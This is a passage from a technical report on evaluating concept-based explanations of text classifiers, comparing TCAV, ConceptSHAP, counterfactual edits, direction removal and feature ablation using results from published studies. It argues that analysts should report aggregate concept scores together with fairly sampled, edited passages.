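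### How TCAV compared with the edits

Abraham and colleagues then tested whether explanation methods could predict the effect of each edit without seeing the edited review. The effect is a list of changes, one for each of the five star ratings. The table gives three average errors for a RoBERTa classifier. The direction error is the cosine distance between the predicted and measured changes, which is 0 for a perfect match and about 1 for a guess. The size error measures only the difference in their size, and the combined error reflects both direction and size.

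| Method | Direction error | Size error | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| Comparison with another review | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.83 |
| S-Learner | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| INLP | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| TCAV | 1.01 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| ConceptSHAP | 1.06 | 0.61 | 1.24 |

The comparison method, a simple baseline, finds another original review with the desired opinions on all four aspects and takes the difference between the classifier's outputs on the two reviews. S-Learner predicts the classifier's output from the four opinions alone. INLP removes the concept from the representation, and ConceptSHAP divides credit among several concept vectors.

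TCAV did no better than chance at predicting the direction of the effect, partly because of how Abraham and colleagues adapted it. Their "food" vector separated reviews that express an opinion on food from reviews that don't, and TCAV had no information about whether an edit improved the food or spoiled it. Those two edits have opposite effects, so a method that gives similar estimates for both will get the direction wrong about half the time. INLP had no information about the edit either, but it can get the direction right from the review itself, because removing a complaint about food tends to raise the rating and removing praise tends to lower it.

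TCAV's size error and combined error are almost equal, which implies that its estimates were close to zero. These estimates were sensitivities, which measure the change per small step along the vector, whereas an edit can move the representation a long way. The results are therefore evidence against using raw sensitivity to predict an edit's effect, but they are weaker evidence about TCAV's usual score, which uses only the sensitivity's sign.

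### Structural counterfactuals

Human edits are expensive, and nobody can be sure what else an editor changed. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) avoids both problems by generating texts from an explicit causal model. Its three datasets contain interviews with nurses about workplace violence, forum posts describing symptoms, and personal statements from job applicants. Each dataset has at least eight concepts and a diagram specifying which concepts influence which.

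To create an applicant's statement, a program first draws values for concepts such as gender, education and work experience. Each value depends partly on the concepts that influence it and partly on chance. GPT-4o then turns these values into text, using a randomly chosen persona and a template based on a real statement.

To create a *structural counterfactual*, the program changes one concept and keeps every randomly chosen element the same, including the persona and the template. It recalculates the concepts that depend on the changed one, and GPT-4o writes the statement again with its randomness turned off. The differences between the two statements follow the causal model, and the difference between the classifier's outputs is the effect that an explanation should predict.

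The table shows results averaged over the three datasets and five models, which range from a small fine-tuned encoder to GPT-4o. The error combines the three measures used for the restaurant reviews. *Order-faithfulness* is how often a method correctly ranks two concept changes by the size of their effect on a class, so guessing would score about 0.5.

| Method | Error | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
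| Matching by a fine-tuned encoder | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Matching by predicted concepts | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Matching by general sentence similarity | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Rewriting by a language model | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Removing the concept's directions (LEACE) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

The matching methods look for an existing text that has the changed concept but otherwise resembles the original. The best of them measures resemblance with an encoder trained on the same prediction task. LEACE instead deletes the information about a concept that a linear classifier could read from the model's representation. Toker and colleagues tested LEACE only on models with public weights, and only on the symptom posts, because it is clear what removing a concept means for a headache but not for an age.

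They also ranked concepts by overall importance. For an encoder trained on the symptom posts, the three concepts with the greatest measured effects were sensitivity to light, facial pain and dizziness. Of these, a version of ConceptSHAP that uses TCAV's vectors had only dizziness in its top three, and its other two were nasal congestion and weakness. The best matching method had the same top three as the measured effects, but in a different order.

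Rewriting by a language model had done better than matching on the restaurant reviews. Toker and colleagues suggest this was because the standard there was human edits, which language models imitate well. The new datasets use a different kind of standard. In the applicants' statements, gender affects an applicant's quality only through concepts such as education and work experience, so changing the gender can change those too, and the measured effect includes all of these changes.

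To test whether a classifier uses the applicant's gender itself, an analyst should hold education and experience fixed, even though the resulting applicant may be less typical. A low score on this benchmark is therefore a reason to state which concepts the editor had to keep constant, not to give up on careful edits. GPT-4o may also change wording unrelated to the concept when it writes the second text, and the measured effect includes the classifier's response to those changes.

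### Removing the direction from the representation

The second test changes the passage's representation, not its text. The analyst subtracts the concept's part from the representation, as in the earlier definition of effect, and runs the rest of the network to compute the class score. The analyst doesn't have to write any text, so they can run this test on every passage in the collection.

Removing a concept's vector tests the concept's effect only if the vector represents nothing else. If the "music" vector also represents praise, removing it removes praise too, and the score will fall even if the classifier ignores music. The rest of the network must also handle the altered representation sensibly, even though real text may never produce it. One precaution is to remove random directions as well, changing the representation by the same amount each time. If the score falls as much for those,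 the drop is due to general damage rather than the loss of the concept.

Subtracting one direction may also leave much of the concept behind. INLP therefore trains a linear classifier to detect the concept, removes the direction it used, and repeats with a new one. In the restaurant reviews, Abraham and colleagues had to repeat this four or five times before the concept was no longer detectable. A single subtraction would have left information that the sentiment classifier could still use.

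Backup mechanisms in the network can have the same result. Suppose the class score is the larger of two internal values, both of which detect threats. For one letter, the values are 6 and 5. Removing the first lowers the score only to 5, and removing the second changes nothing, even though the score comes entirely from the threat. Removing both lowers the score to zero. Similarly, if the analyst removes a concept from one token at an early layer, later layers may restore it from the other tokens.

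If removing a concept has little effect on the prediction, the classifier may not use the concept, or the removal may have been incomplete. A large effect is therefore better evidence than a small one, provided that removing random directions has little effect.

### Concepts that predict the output but do little when removed

Zhao, Joty and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Language Models' Predictions with High-Impact Concepts*, found that a set of concepts can predict a classifier's labels accurately even though removing any one of them hardly affects that accuracy. They used ConceptSHAP to extract ten concepts from a BERT classifier of film reviews. A small network then rebuilt the classifier's representation from those ten values alone. With the rebuilt representation, the classifier gave its original label 95.84% of the time. Setting one concept to zero changed that figure by only 0.06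 percentage points on average.

A concept might accompany whatever the classifier uses without affecting the label. The HI-Concept paper compares this to ice cream and sunburn. Hot weather causes both, so ice cream sales predict sunburn, but banning ice cream would not prevent it. HI-Concept adds a term to the training objective that favors concepts whose removal changes the prediction. Its ten concepts recovered 94.53% of the labels, and removing one changed that figure by 9.47 points.

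Redundancy could also explain the tiny effect. Film reviews have only two labels, and if several of the ten concepts track whether a review is favourable, the classifier can still use the others when one is removed. Removing a concept did move the predicted probabilities by 0.05 on average, but this rarely changed a label.

In a comparison on news stories, Zhao and colleagues trained HI-Concept with and without the extra term. Both versions recovered 99.9% of the labels, but removing a concept changed that rate by 10.54 points with the term and 2.95 without it. The classifier was the same in both cases, so how much a concept seems to matter depends partly on how the method divides information among concepts, which the recovery rate does not measure.

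For each of 100 news stories, Zhao and colleagues also asked four people to choose up to three words that did most to cause the predicted label. HI-Concept gave these words an average score of 0.83, compared with 0.41 for ConceptSHAP. Zhao and colleagues treat the chosen words as the correct answer, but the four people could only judge which words ought to matter. The result is therefore evidence that HI-Concept's explanations are more plausible, while the evidence for faithfulness comes from the removal tests.

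### Positive sensitivity and changed labels

A concept can push every input towards a class without changing many labels. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, 2025) compares TCAV scores with the *probability of sufficiency*, the probability that changing a concept would be enough to change the prediction. The framework combines the classifier with a causal model of the concepts and a generator that produces the altered input.

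They tried it on photographs of celebrities, with a classifier trained to predict whether people had labelled a face as attractive. The table covers women the classifier labelled as not attractive, and its last column includes only young women.

| Change to the picture | TCAV score | Share whose label changed |
|---|---|---|
| Arched eyebrows added | 0.995 | 0.034 |
| Bushy eyebrows removed | 0.835 | 0.000 |
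| Big nose removed | 0.745 | 0.574 |
| Pointy nose added | 0.660 | 0.350 |
| Smile added | 0.642 | 0.242 |

Arched eyebrows have an almost perfect TCAV score, but adding them changed only 3.4% of the labels. Bjøru and colleagues suggest that the eyebrow vector also captured correlated concepts, while the generator changed only the eyebrows. But even a vector that captured only eyebrows could give this result, because the TCAV score counts every positive sensitivity equally, however small, while a label changes only if the classifier's score crosses the decision boundary.

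The framework makes the choice between total and isolated effects explicit. In its causal model, makeup also affects whether a woman seems to have a pointy nose or arched eyebrows. When Bjøru and colleagues let these change along with the makeup, the probability of sufficiency was 0.41. When they changed the makeup alone, it was 0.35. The first figure measures the total effect and the second the isolated effect, so they don't conflict, but the first depends on the causal model being right.

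The generator can cause side effects. It treats age as either young or old, so when it adds a smile to a borderline face, it may also make the face younger, and that change rather than the smile may alter the label. Pictures with added grey hair were visibly lower in quality. A language model that rewrites letters could have similar side effects, such as correcting the spelling while removing a threat.

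In a passage that already contains the concept, the concept is *necessary* if the label would change without it. A threat may be enough for the classifier to label a calm letter urgent, but unnecessary in a letter with three other reasons for urgency. Adding threats to calm letters tests whether a threat is enough, and removing them from threatening letters tests whether it is necessary.

### Switching off features chosen by reading passages

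The third test sets a sparse autoencoder feature to zero and runs the rest of the classifier. It assumes that the feature covers the whole concept and that zero is a normal value for it. As earlier examples showed, a more specific feature may have absorbed part of the concept, or several features may cancel one another out, so removing one does damage unrelated to its meaning. The autoencoder also reconstructs the representation imperfectly, and this test can't measure the effect of whatever it leaves out.

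In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks and colleagues (2024) used a feature-removal method called SHIFT to test whether people who read a feature's top passages can tell if a classifier should be using it, a question close to the subject of this report. They trained a classifier to distinguish professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training set were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could succeed in training by detecting gender. The test set contained equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses.

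Marks and colleagues identified 67 features that influenced the classifier's predictions. They read the passages that most activated each one in a large general text collection, and looked at which words the language model became more or less likely to produce when the feature was removed. They judged 55 features irrelevant to profession, many of them because they concerned gender, and set those to zero. The table shows accuracy on the balanced test set. The last column shows accuracy on whichever of the four groups the classifier handled worst.

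| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 features removed after reading | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| The same, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features removed using gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Gender accuracy is how often the classifier's output matched gender rather than profession, so 50% is ideal. The fourth row gives the results when Marks and colleagues used the balanced data to find the 55 features most responsible for detecting gender. Human judgement did as well on overall accuracy and better on the worst group, without labels that separated gender from profession.

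This is the most direct evidence that reading passages can lead to correct decisions about a text classifier. But the task was easier than usual, because the readers saw each feature's effect on words as well as its top passages, and they examined only features already known to influence the classifier. They removed 55 of the 67 features, so the result doesn't show how often they were right about a single feature. Removing 55 at random would show how much the reading contributed.

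Gender is also unusually easy to recognise in text. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, reports an accuracy of 85.6% after removing only the ten features at the model's input, where each token still has a fixed vector. Deleting pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies and training a new classifier gave 93.7%, without an autoencoder. The post concludes that the dataset is too simple to validate the method, not that the method is bad. A reader who sees ten passages with "she" highlighted will probably name the feature correctly. Telling threats from anger is harder, and the experiment provides little evidence about how well a reader would do it.

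Later work turned the experiment into a benchmark for autoencoders. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) replaced the human readers with a language model, or with a classifier trained to detect the unwanted concept, and scored each autoencoder by

$$\frac{A_{\text{abl}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{base}}}$$

where the three accuracies are those after removal, before removal, and for a classifier trained directly on the desired concept. By this formula, the human readers' choices would score (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86. *SAEBench* (2025) includes a version of the test that adds Amazon product reviews to the biographies. The automated versions make it easier to compare autoencoders, but when a classifier picks the features, the score no longer says anything about reading.

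### Editing the passages that contribute most

An analyst can combine reading and testing by editing the passages that contribute most to an importance score. Suppose the concept is "threat" and the classifier has marked several hundred threatening letters as urgent. The analyst takes the 30 letters with the highest contributions and, for comparison, 30 random letters from the rest of the group. Each letter gets two edits. One removes every threat, and the other changes a passage of about the same length but leaves the threats in. The results might look like this:

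| Letters | Label changes without the threats | Label changes after the control edit |
|---|---|---|
| 30 highest contributions | 21 (70%) | 2 (7%) |
| 30 random letters | 9 (30%) | 2 (7%) |

The control edits measure how often the label changes just because someone altered the letter. This rate is only 7%, so there is little doubt that the threats matter in the top group. The random letters show that the top group is not typical. With only 30 random letters, the 95% confidence interval for the true share runs from about 17% to 48%, but even the upper end is well below the top group's 70%. Reporting only the first row would greatly exaggerate how many decisions depend on threats.

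The analyst should decide in advance what counts as a change. Counting changed labels is easy to understand but misses threats that contribute to the prediction without deciding it. To cover those cases, the analyst can add a second measure, such as the share of letters whose raw class score falls by more than it did in nine out of ten control edits. Raw scores are safer than probabilities because a probability close to 1 may barely move even when the raw score falls.

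Ranking by contribution can miss letters whose labels depend on the concept, because contribution can be zero where the class score has levelled off. The letter with a threat in every line would never reach the top 30, although its label may depend entirely on threats. The analyst should therefore also edit some letters where the concept is strongly present but its contribution is low.

Running the removal test on the same letters helps explain the results. The two tests can disagree, and the pattern of results suggests where to look next.

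| Editing the text | Removing the direction | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction moves | Prediction moves | The classifier uses the concept, and the vector captures it |
| Prediction moves | No change | The vector misses part of the concept, or the network has a backup |
| No change | Prediction moves | The vector contains something else that the classifier uses |
| No change | No change | The classifier doesn't need the concept in this passage |

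The third row shows what would happen to the letter that seemed urgent because of its threat if the "threat" vector also encoded the word "URGENT". Editing out the threat leaves the subject line, so the label stays the same. Removing the vector's direction removes the information about both, so the label changes. If deleting only the subject line also changed the label, that would confirm that the label depends on the subject line.

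## The argument for reporting scores and passages together

After computing a score, reading passages and editing some of them, an analyst has to decide what to report. The shortest option is the score by itself. The argument for adding the passages has four premises:

1. The same aggregate score can come from very different sets of passages.
2. Knowing which set it came from changes what a reader should conclude about the classifier.
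3. Readers can tell such sets apart.
4. Passages alone do not show how much a concept matters.

All four are open to objection, and the evidence is weakest for the claim about readers.

### The same score from different passages

Concepts A and B had the same mean contribution, although A's came from 1,000 passages and B's almost entirely from five. A sceptic could say that this calls for better statistics rather than reading the passages. Both the effective number of passages and a histogram of the contributions would distinguish A from B.

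Such figures describe how the contributions are spread, but not what the passages contain. In the earlier example of 1,000 complaint letters, 50 real threats contribute 4 each to "threat" and 300 legal footers contribute 1 each, for a mean of 0.5. Their effective number is 500² / 1,100, or about 227. Another company's letters could have the same contributions, but with the 300 smaller ones coming from mild threats. The mean, maximum, effective number, histogram and any other statistic computed from the contributions alone would then be the same for both companies, even though footers supply 60% of the first company's score and none of the second's. A program that detects footers could find the difference, but someone would first have to think of looking for footers.

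### How passages change the conclusion

In *FIND*, Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020) used this kind of difference to decide which of a classifier's features to switch off. They trained small convolutional networks, which scan a text for short phrases, with 30 features feeding a linear output layer. For each feature, they drew a word cloud of the training phrases that activated it. Ten crowd workers looked at each cloud and chose the class it suited, or answered that it could be either. If the majority did not choose the class that the feature's weight supported, the researchers switched the feature off and then retrained the output layer.

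This rule requires both the weight and the cloud. The weight shows which class the feature pushes towards, and the cloud shows whether the feature's phrases are a good reason to choose that class.

One of the classifiers separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. Many of its prominent words for atheism were people's names, such as Keith and Schneider, which would be useless on other texts. The weights on those features described the classifier correctly, but someone who saw only the weights would have had no reason to treat "Keith" differently from "atheists". After about 14 of the 30 features were switched off based on the workers' answers, the F1 score fell from 0.853 to 0.828 on newsgroup posts and rose from 0.731 to 0.799 on a separate collection of religious web pages.

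An analyst who only wants to compare two classifiers might manage with the scores alone. Nejadgholi and colleagues recommend their magnitude score for this purpose. If both classifiers are run on the same letters, a fault in the concept examples should affect both scores, so the difference between them might still be informative.

Each classifier has its own representation, so the analyst has to learn a separate concept vector for each one, and the same examples can produce a fault in one vector but not another. Suppose the first classifier's mean contribution score is 0.5, with 0.3 of that coming from footers, while the second's is 0.3, all of it from real threats. Real threats then contribute 0.2 to the first score and 0.3 to the second, so the second classifier relies more on threats even though its score is lower.

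The score alone is more useful when the classifier and the vector stay the same and only the letters change, as in a monthly check. A jump in the score is then a reason to read the passages again. A steady score is only mildly reassuring, because a rise in footers could offset a fall in threats.

### What readers notice and what they miss

In a first experiment, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues tested whether people could judge features from word clouds. They trained classifiers on 500 restaurant reviews, so that some features would be good and others poor, and ranked the features by how well workers' answers matched the classifiers' weights. Switching off the ten highest-ranked features lowered accuracy considerably, while switching off the ten lowest-ranked raised it slightly. For product reviews, switching off the ten lowest-ranked features lowered accuracy slightly, so even those features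 were of some use.

In the next experiment, a classifier had to tell surgeons from nurses by their biographies, and the training data linked each profession to a gender. Switching off about 11 features based on the workers' answers lowered a measure of how far false positive rates differ between men and women from 0.250 to 0.163, and the same measure for false negatives from 0.338 to 0.149. However, most workers recognised the profession in phrases such as "his surgical expertise" and "she supervises nursing students" and approved the features that responded to them, although the instructions firmly told them not to count gendered words as evidence. One annotator then switched off every feature with gendered words in its prominent phrases, which reduced the bias further and lowered F1 only from 0.950 to 0.933.

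On abusive language, the workers' choices made the gender bias worse. Many of the remaining features responded to phrases that were both abusive and about women. Applying the stricter rule switched off 18 of the 30 features and reduced the bias on most measures, but it also lowered F1 by 4% on the dataset used for training.

People can therefore find the concept they are asked about but overlook the accompanying content that makes a passage spurious. More specific questions help, since "Does this phrase mention gender?" is easier to answer reliably than "Is this phrase relevant to nursing?" For the complaint letters, an analyst could ask readers to mark any threat and then, separately, list everything else the letters have in common.

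Readers also disagree about names. *Objectifying the Subjective* (2025), a study of how people interpret groups of related words, describes an analysis of survey answers about immigration in which two of the groups shared five words, but the researchers had named one "deportation with jail" and the other "deportation without jail". Few people would infer that distinction from the words alone. The paper argues that people can label the same material differently without it being any less interpretable. For a concept report, then, it matters more that readers agree on whether each passage contains a threat, under a written definition, than on what to call the whole set.

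Better concepts can make the reader's task easier. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a classifier that learns 20 concepts without labels and computes its class scores from the total strength of each concept in a text. During training, GPT-4o is given the ten strongest examples of each concept and describes what they share. A smaller language model then highlights the words in other texts that fit this description, and training adjusts the concept to activate on those words. The classifier was about as accurate as an ordinary RoBERTa classifier on all seven datasets tested.

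They then showed people four cases at a time, one of which did not belong with the others. People found the odd one out 70% to 90% of the time, depending on the dataset, compared with 43% to 85% for ConceptSHAP and 25% for guessing. This is good evidence that readers can tell sets of examples apart, but it does not show that they would name the difference correctly. For example, someone could pick a necktie out of a row of pinstripes and still believe that the row represented executives.

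Another worry is that whoever writes the report will choose extracts that make the explanation look good, even without meaning to. If an analyst ranks the first company's letters by contribution, the top 50 all contain real threats, so an honest list of the top ten looks perfect even though footers supply most of the score. Setting a sampling rule in advance deals with this better than relying on the analyst's honesty. If the analyst draws ten letters with probability proportional to their contribution, about six will be letters that score because of their footers, and the chance of drawing none of these is roughly 1 in 10,000. Blind reading then guards against readers who find threats because they expect them.

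### Typical cases and exceptions

Even an honest selection of typical passages leaves something out. In *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability*, Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016) argue that typical examples, or prototypes, are rarely enough to convey a complex collection. People also need *criticisms*, examples of what the prototypes fail to capture. The comparison behind their method can be written as

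$$g(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} k(x, x_i) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} k(x, z_j)$$

where $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are the texts in the collection, $z_1, \dots, z_m$ are the prototypes, and $k$ measures how similar two texts are. A positive value means that the collection has more texts like $x$ than the prototypes would suggest.

This exposes the problem when applied to the 350 letters that contribute to "threat". Let $k$ be 1 for two letters of the same kind and 0 otherwise, and let the prototypes be the ten letters with the highest contributions, all real threats. Letters with footers make up 86% of the 350 and none of the prototypes, so each gets a value of 0.86 − 0 = 0.86. A letter with a real threat gets 0.14 − 1 = −0.86. A reader looking for what the top ten fail to represent would therefore find the letters with footers.

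In a pilot study of the method, people found the combination of prototypes and criticisms useful for understanding and reasoning. This is limited evidence, and the study did not concern classifier explanations. An unusual passage is also not necessarily spurious. For example, a very polite threat is unusual but still a threat. The analyst has to read the exceptions and state which of the three conditions for support, if any, each one fails.

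Literary scholars already use a classifier's errors in this way. *On Classification with Large Language Models in Cultural Analytics* (Bamman, Chang and colleagues, 2024) describes a study that looked closely at the poems a classifier wrongly called haiku and the haiku it missed, to question where the boundary of the form lies. The equivalent for the concept "threat" is to print a letter that contains a threat but does not activate the concept.

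### Reading the top documents in social science

Social scientists have long combined numbers with close reading when studying large collections of text. Many use topic models, which find groups of words that tend to occur together, called topics, and estimate how much of each document belongs to each topic. *Text as Data* (Grimmer and Stewart, 2013), a guide to such methods, warns that they "are no substitute for careful thought and close reading". The last of its four principles is "Validate, Validate, Validate" (reproduced in MIT lecture slides, 2016).

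Nelson (2020), in *Computational Grounded Theory*, set out three steps: find patterns by computer, read selected documents to interpret and correct those patterns, and test the corrected patterns with further calculations. The example was a study of women's organisations in Chicago and New York in two periods. Nelson fitted a 40-topic model, read the ten highest-ranked documents for each of the 12 most prominent topics, and published excerpts from the top two.

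The article gives figures with its quotations. One passage describes how Hull House, a Chicago organisation, started services such as a playground and a public bath that the city later took over. Nelson reports that 98% of the words in that document belong to the "public institutions" topic, and that this topic accounts for 28% of all the words in Hull House's documents. These figures show how strongly the passage represents the topic and how common the topic is. A report on a classifier also needs the passage's effect on the class score because a classifier, unlike a topic model, makes decisions that the topic could influence.

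Nelson warns that researchers can give more weight to passages that confirm what they already believe, and argues that choosing quotations by topic weight lets readers trust that they are representative. That claim goes too far, because the highest-ranked documents are the purest examples of a topic and may not be typical of it. In Nelson's own ranking for "movement history", the top ten documents are all sections of a single 1973 article, "The Power of History", so they are excellent evidence about that article but not ten independent pieces of evidence about the topic.

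*Computational grounded theory revisited* (2022) argues more broadly that the approach wrongly assumes a researcher can understand texts after limited reading and can rely on indirect validation. Validation is less of a problem for classifiers, because an analyst can edit a passage and run the classifier again. Limited reading is just as much of a problem, though, because an outsider might mistake the company's standard footer for a customer's own words, while someone who knows the company's letters would recognise it at once.

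Recent studies use language models for part of this work. In *Educational Short Videos* (2026), a language model proposed names for 16 topics, and two researchers checked each name against the topic's 12 strongest terms and eight representative titles. They could change the name but not the topic's contents or its measured frequency. Two annotators did similar checks for *Topical Shifts in the Dark Web* (2026) and corrected names that did not fit the documents. Keeping names separate from measurements also suits concept scores. Renaming "threat" as "threats and legal footers" leaves the score at 0.5, but a reader will draw a different conclusion from it.

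### Why passages cannot replace the score

A reader who sees ten clear threats can't tell from them whether the threats decided the labels or barely affected them. *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence against the idea that concepts with clear, consistent passages are usually the important ones.

One study tested 100 neurons and 100 sparse autoencoder features from Pythia-70M, a small language model. It measured the influence of each one by amplifying it slightly or removing it and recording the change in the output. It measured readability by calculating the similarity in meaning of the most activating words and the context words that mattered most to the activation. The correlation between influence and readability was between 0.0 and 0.3. Pythia-70M predicts words instead of assigning labels, so the correlation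 could differ for a text classifier. Even so, a convincing set of passages is a poor substitute for a measurement of influence.

A more serious objection is that causal tests could make both the score and the passages unnecessary. If an analyst edits the threats out of a random sample of letters and the label changes in 30% of them, the classifier depends on threats in about 30% of letters. The analyst then seems to have little need for a concept vector.

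This does make some scores unnecessary. An auditor with one question about threats and the money for careful edits can leave out the TCAV score. But the 30% is also an aggregate score, so it doesn't show whether the changed labels come from letters with all kinds of threats or only from those that threaten legal action. The edits also measure only the effect of what the editor thought to remove. An editor who deletes threats leaves the footers in place, and would not discover their effect without reading the high-scoring letters that contain no threats.

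Causal tests therefore work best as part of the evidence reported with the score. Printing an original letter beside its edited version, with the class score for each, lets a reader check that the threat was there, that the edit removed it and that the class score changed. Editing is slow, so concept scores remain useful for deciding what to test. Testing 200 concepts on 60 letters each, with a control edit for every real one, would take 24,000 edits.

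### Whether explanations help people predict the classifier

The score and the passages could both be accurate and still be of little use. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes an explanation's *utility*, whether it helps someone achieve a goal, from its plausibility and faithfulness. One common goal is predicting what the classifier will do with a new text, and a person's accuracy at this is called *simulatability*.

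Poché and colleagues used language models in place of people to measure how well explanations help a user predict a classifier's labels. In their method, ConSim, the simulated user first gets a description of the task, sometimes with the most important concepts for each class. It may then see example texts with the classifier's labels, sometimes with each concept's importance for that text. Finally, it predicts the classifier's labels for new texts that come without explanations. With GPT-4o-mini as the user, testing 24,560 combinations of dataset, classifier, explanation method and other settings cost about $7.

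When the user could see the real class names, explanations made no measurable difference. The language model could already tell a surgeon's biography from a nurse's, so it probably solved the task itself and ignored the concepts. When the researchers replaced the names with labels such as "Class_0", explanations clearly helped. Across all settings, however, concepts from two standard mathematical decompositions, principal component analysis and singular value decomposition, ranked below giving no explanation.

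Poché and colleagues compared presenting a concept as the five words that activate it most strongly with presenting it as a readable label from a list written by another language model. The words ranked higher overall, which favours showing some of the material rather than only a name for it. However, once the user had the overall importance scores, adding importance values for individual example texts brought no further gain.

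That second result counts somewhat against printing passages with their contributions. But Poché and colleagues chose the example texts to represent the dataset, not because those texts drove the scores. Also, a user who received the overall scores could see the example texts with or without the extra values. A direct test would give some users only the scores, and others the scores with a sample of the passages that drove them. It should also include concepts with wrong names, since detecting those is the main reason to read passages.

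Sun and colleagues asked people to predict labels, and accuracy rose from 80.8% to 98.3% on beer reviews and from 70.8% to 86.7% on news when they saw explanations. But each explanation was for the same text whose label they were predicting. Poché and colleagues avoid this because it leaks the answer. If an explanation highlights "refreshing" in a beer review, a reader can guess "positive" without learning anything about how the classifier behaves on other reviews.

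### Cost, private text and language models as readers

Reading passages for every feature of a classifier takes a lot of work. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues point out that BERT has 768 features before its output layer, compared with the 30 in their networks. With ten workers per feature, that would mean 7,680 judgements. But a report needs passages only for the concepts it makes claims about. If the scores are used to narrow these to five, with 60 passages each and two readers, the total is 600 readings, or ten hours at a minute each.

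Privacy is a harder limit, because word clouds can reveal sensitive content from the training data, as the same researchers acknowledge, and whole passages reveal far more. A company could let a few authorised people read the original letters and publish only how many supported the concept. It could also change the names and circumstances in the letters before printing them. The analyst should run each rewritten letter through the classifier and report the new values, because small changes in wording can affect both the concept's presence and its effect. Outsiders would still have to trust the count, unless an independent auditor could see the originals.

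Language models can read much more text than people can, but their judgements need checking. Li and colleagues asked three people to rate the readability of concepts from 1 to 5. The raters' rankings agreed well, with an average Kendall's tau of 0.77 for the words that activate a concept. Li and colleagues then tested how well automatic measures matched these ratings. One measure has GPT-4 describe a concept and then use that description to guess where the concept activates. The other, EmbCos, averages the similarity in meaning between the activating words.

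| | GPT-4 score | EmbCos |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with human ratings | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Consistent when repeated | Below the usual standard | Yes |
| Cost | About $1 per concept | Very little |

The cheaper measure matched people's ratings about as well as GPT-4 did, but it also has limits. Li and colleagues adapted it from coherence measures for topic models, and *Labeled Interactive Topic Models* (2023) repeats the criticism that those measures lack validation by human experiments. The comparison with raters partly answers that criticism. But a measure of shared meaning would give a low score to a feature for misspellings, since "freind" and "recieve" have little in common except the mistakes. It would probably give a high score to a list of neckties and suits, whatever the analyst had named it.

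Stronger language models now exist, so the GPT-4 results may understate what an automatic reader can do. Poché and colleagues cite evidence that simulated users tend to agree with people, but acknowledge that there is no proof that people would rank the explanation methods in the same order. An analyst can avoid relying on that assumption by having people read a random subset and correcting the language model's count. If the model marks a share $q$ of all passages as containing the concept, and the subset shows that it marks a share $s$ of passages with the concept and a share $f$ of those without it, then the corrected share is

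$$\hat{p} = \frac{q - f}{s - f}$$

Suppose a language model marks 30% of the 350 letters as containing a threat. In the subset, it marked 90% of the letters with real threats and 20% of the others, perhaps because the footers mention legal action. The corrected share is (0.3 − 0.2) / (0.9 − 0.2), or about 14%, which is 50 letters. Without the correction, the reported count would have been 105. Using a different model from the one that named the concept is also sensible, so that the same misreading is less likely to affect both the name and the check.

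### Four possible outcomes

An aggregate score should count as high if it is clearly above the scores of random concepts in the same classifier. Passages support the concept if most of a fair sample meet the three conditions, including the one that requires an edit or another causal test. There are four possible outcomes, since the score can be high or not and the passages can support the concept or not.

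| Score | Passages | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| High | Support the concept | The classifier relies on the concept in this collection. The report should add how widely. |
| High | Do not support it | Something affects the class score, but there is no evidence that it is the named concept. The analyst should find the cause, then rename the concept or withdraw the score. |
| Low | Support the concept | The concept affects some predictions, but the effect is rare or weak, or the score misses it. |
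| Low | Do not support it | There is no evidence that the classifier uses the concept. A faulty vector could also give this result. |

A high score can be correct even when no passages support it. Nejadgholi and colleagues' score of 0.96 for explicit anti-Asian abuse came from random tweets, which could not confirm it. In such a case, the report should call the classifier *sensitive* to the concept, and the analyst needs abusive tweets to find out whether the classifier relies on that concept.

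Analysts can easily overlook a concept that has a low score but supporting passages, because people rarely read passages for a concept that seems unimportant. But a few violent threats among 10,000 letters can matter a great deal to a moderator, and saturation can make the score understate a concept's effect. An analyst should therefore read some passages for any concept that would matter even if it were rare, whatever its score.

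When neither the score nor the passages suggest that the classifier uses the concept, the natural next step is to write a few texts that plainly contain it. For example, if adding a threat to ordinary letters changes their class scores, the vector failed to capture the concept of a threat. If the scores stay the same, that is some evidence that the classifier ignores threats, at least ones like those the analyst wrote.

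Many real concepts fall between "support" and "do not support". In the first company's letters, threats account for 40% of the score and footers for 60%, and the report should give those shares instead of choosing one label.

### What a report should contain

For each concept it makes a claim about, a report should contain:

- the definition of the concept, with the source of the concept examples and the contrast texts
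- the score, its formula, the layer, the values for random concepts and the variation between runs
- the effective number of passages, or the score without the top few
- the collection searched and the rule for choosing passages, fixed before anyone read them
- passages from high, medium and low activations, each with its presence, its contribution and the classifier's label
- how many of the passages read supported the concept, who read them and whether they read blind
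- some of the passages that failed, with the reason, in proportion to how often they occurred
- the results of editing, with control edits.

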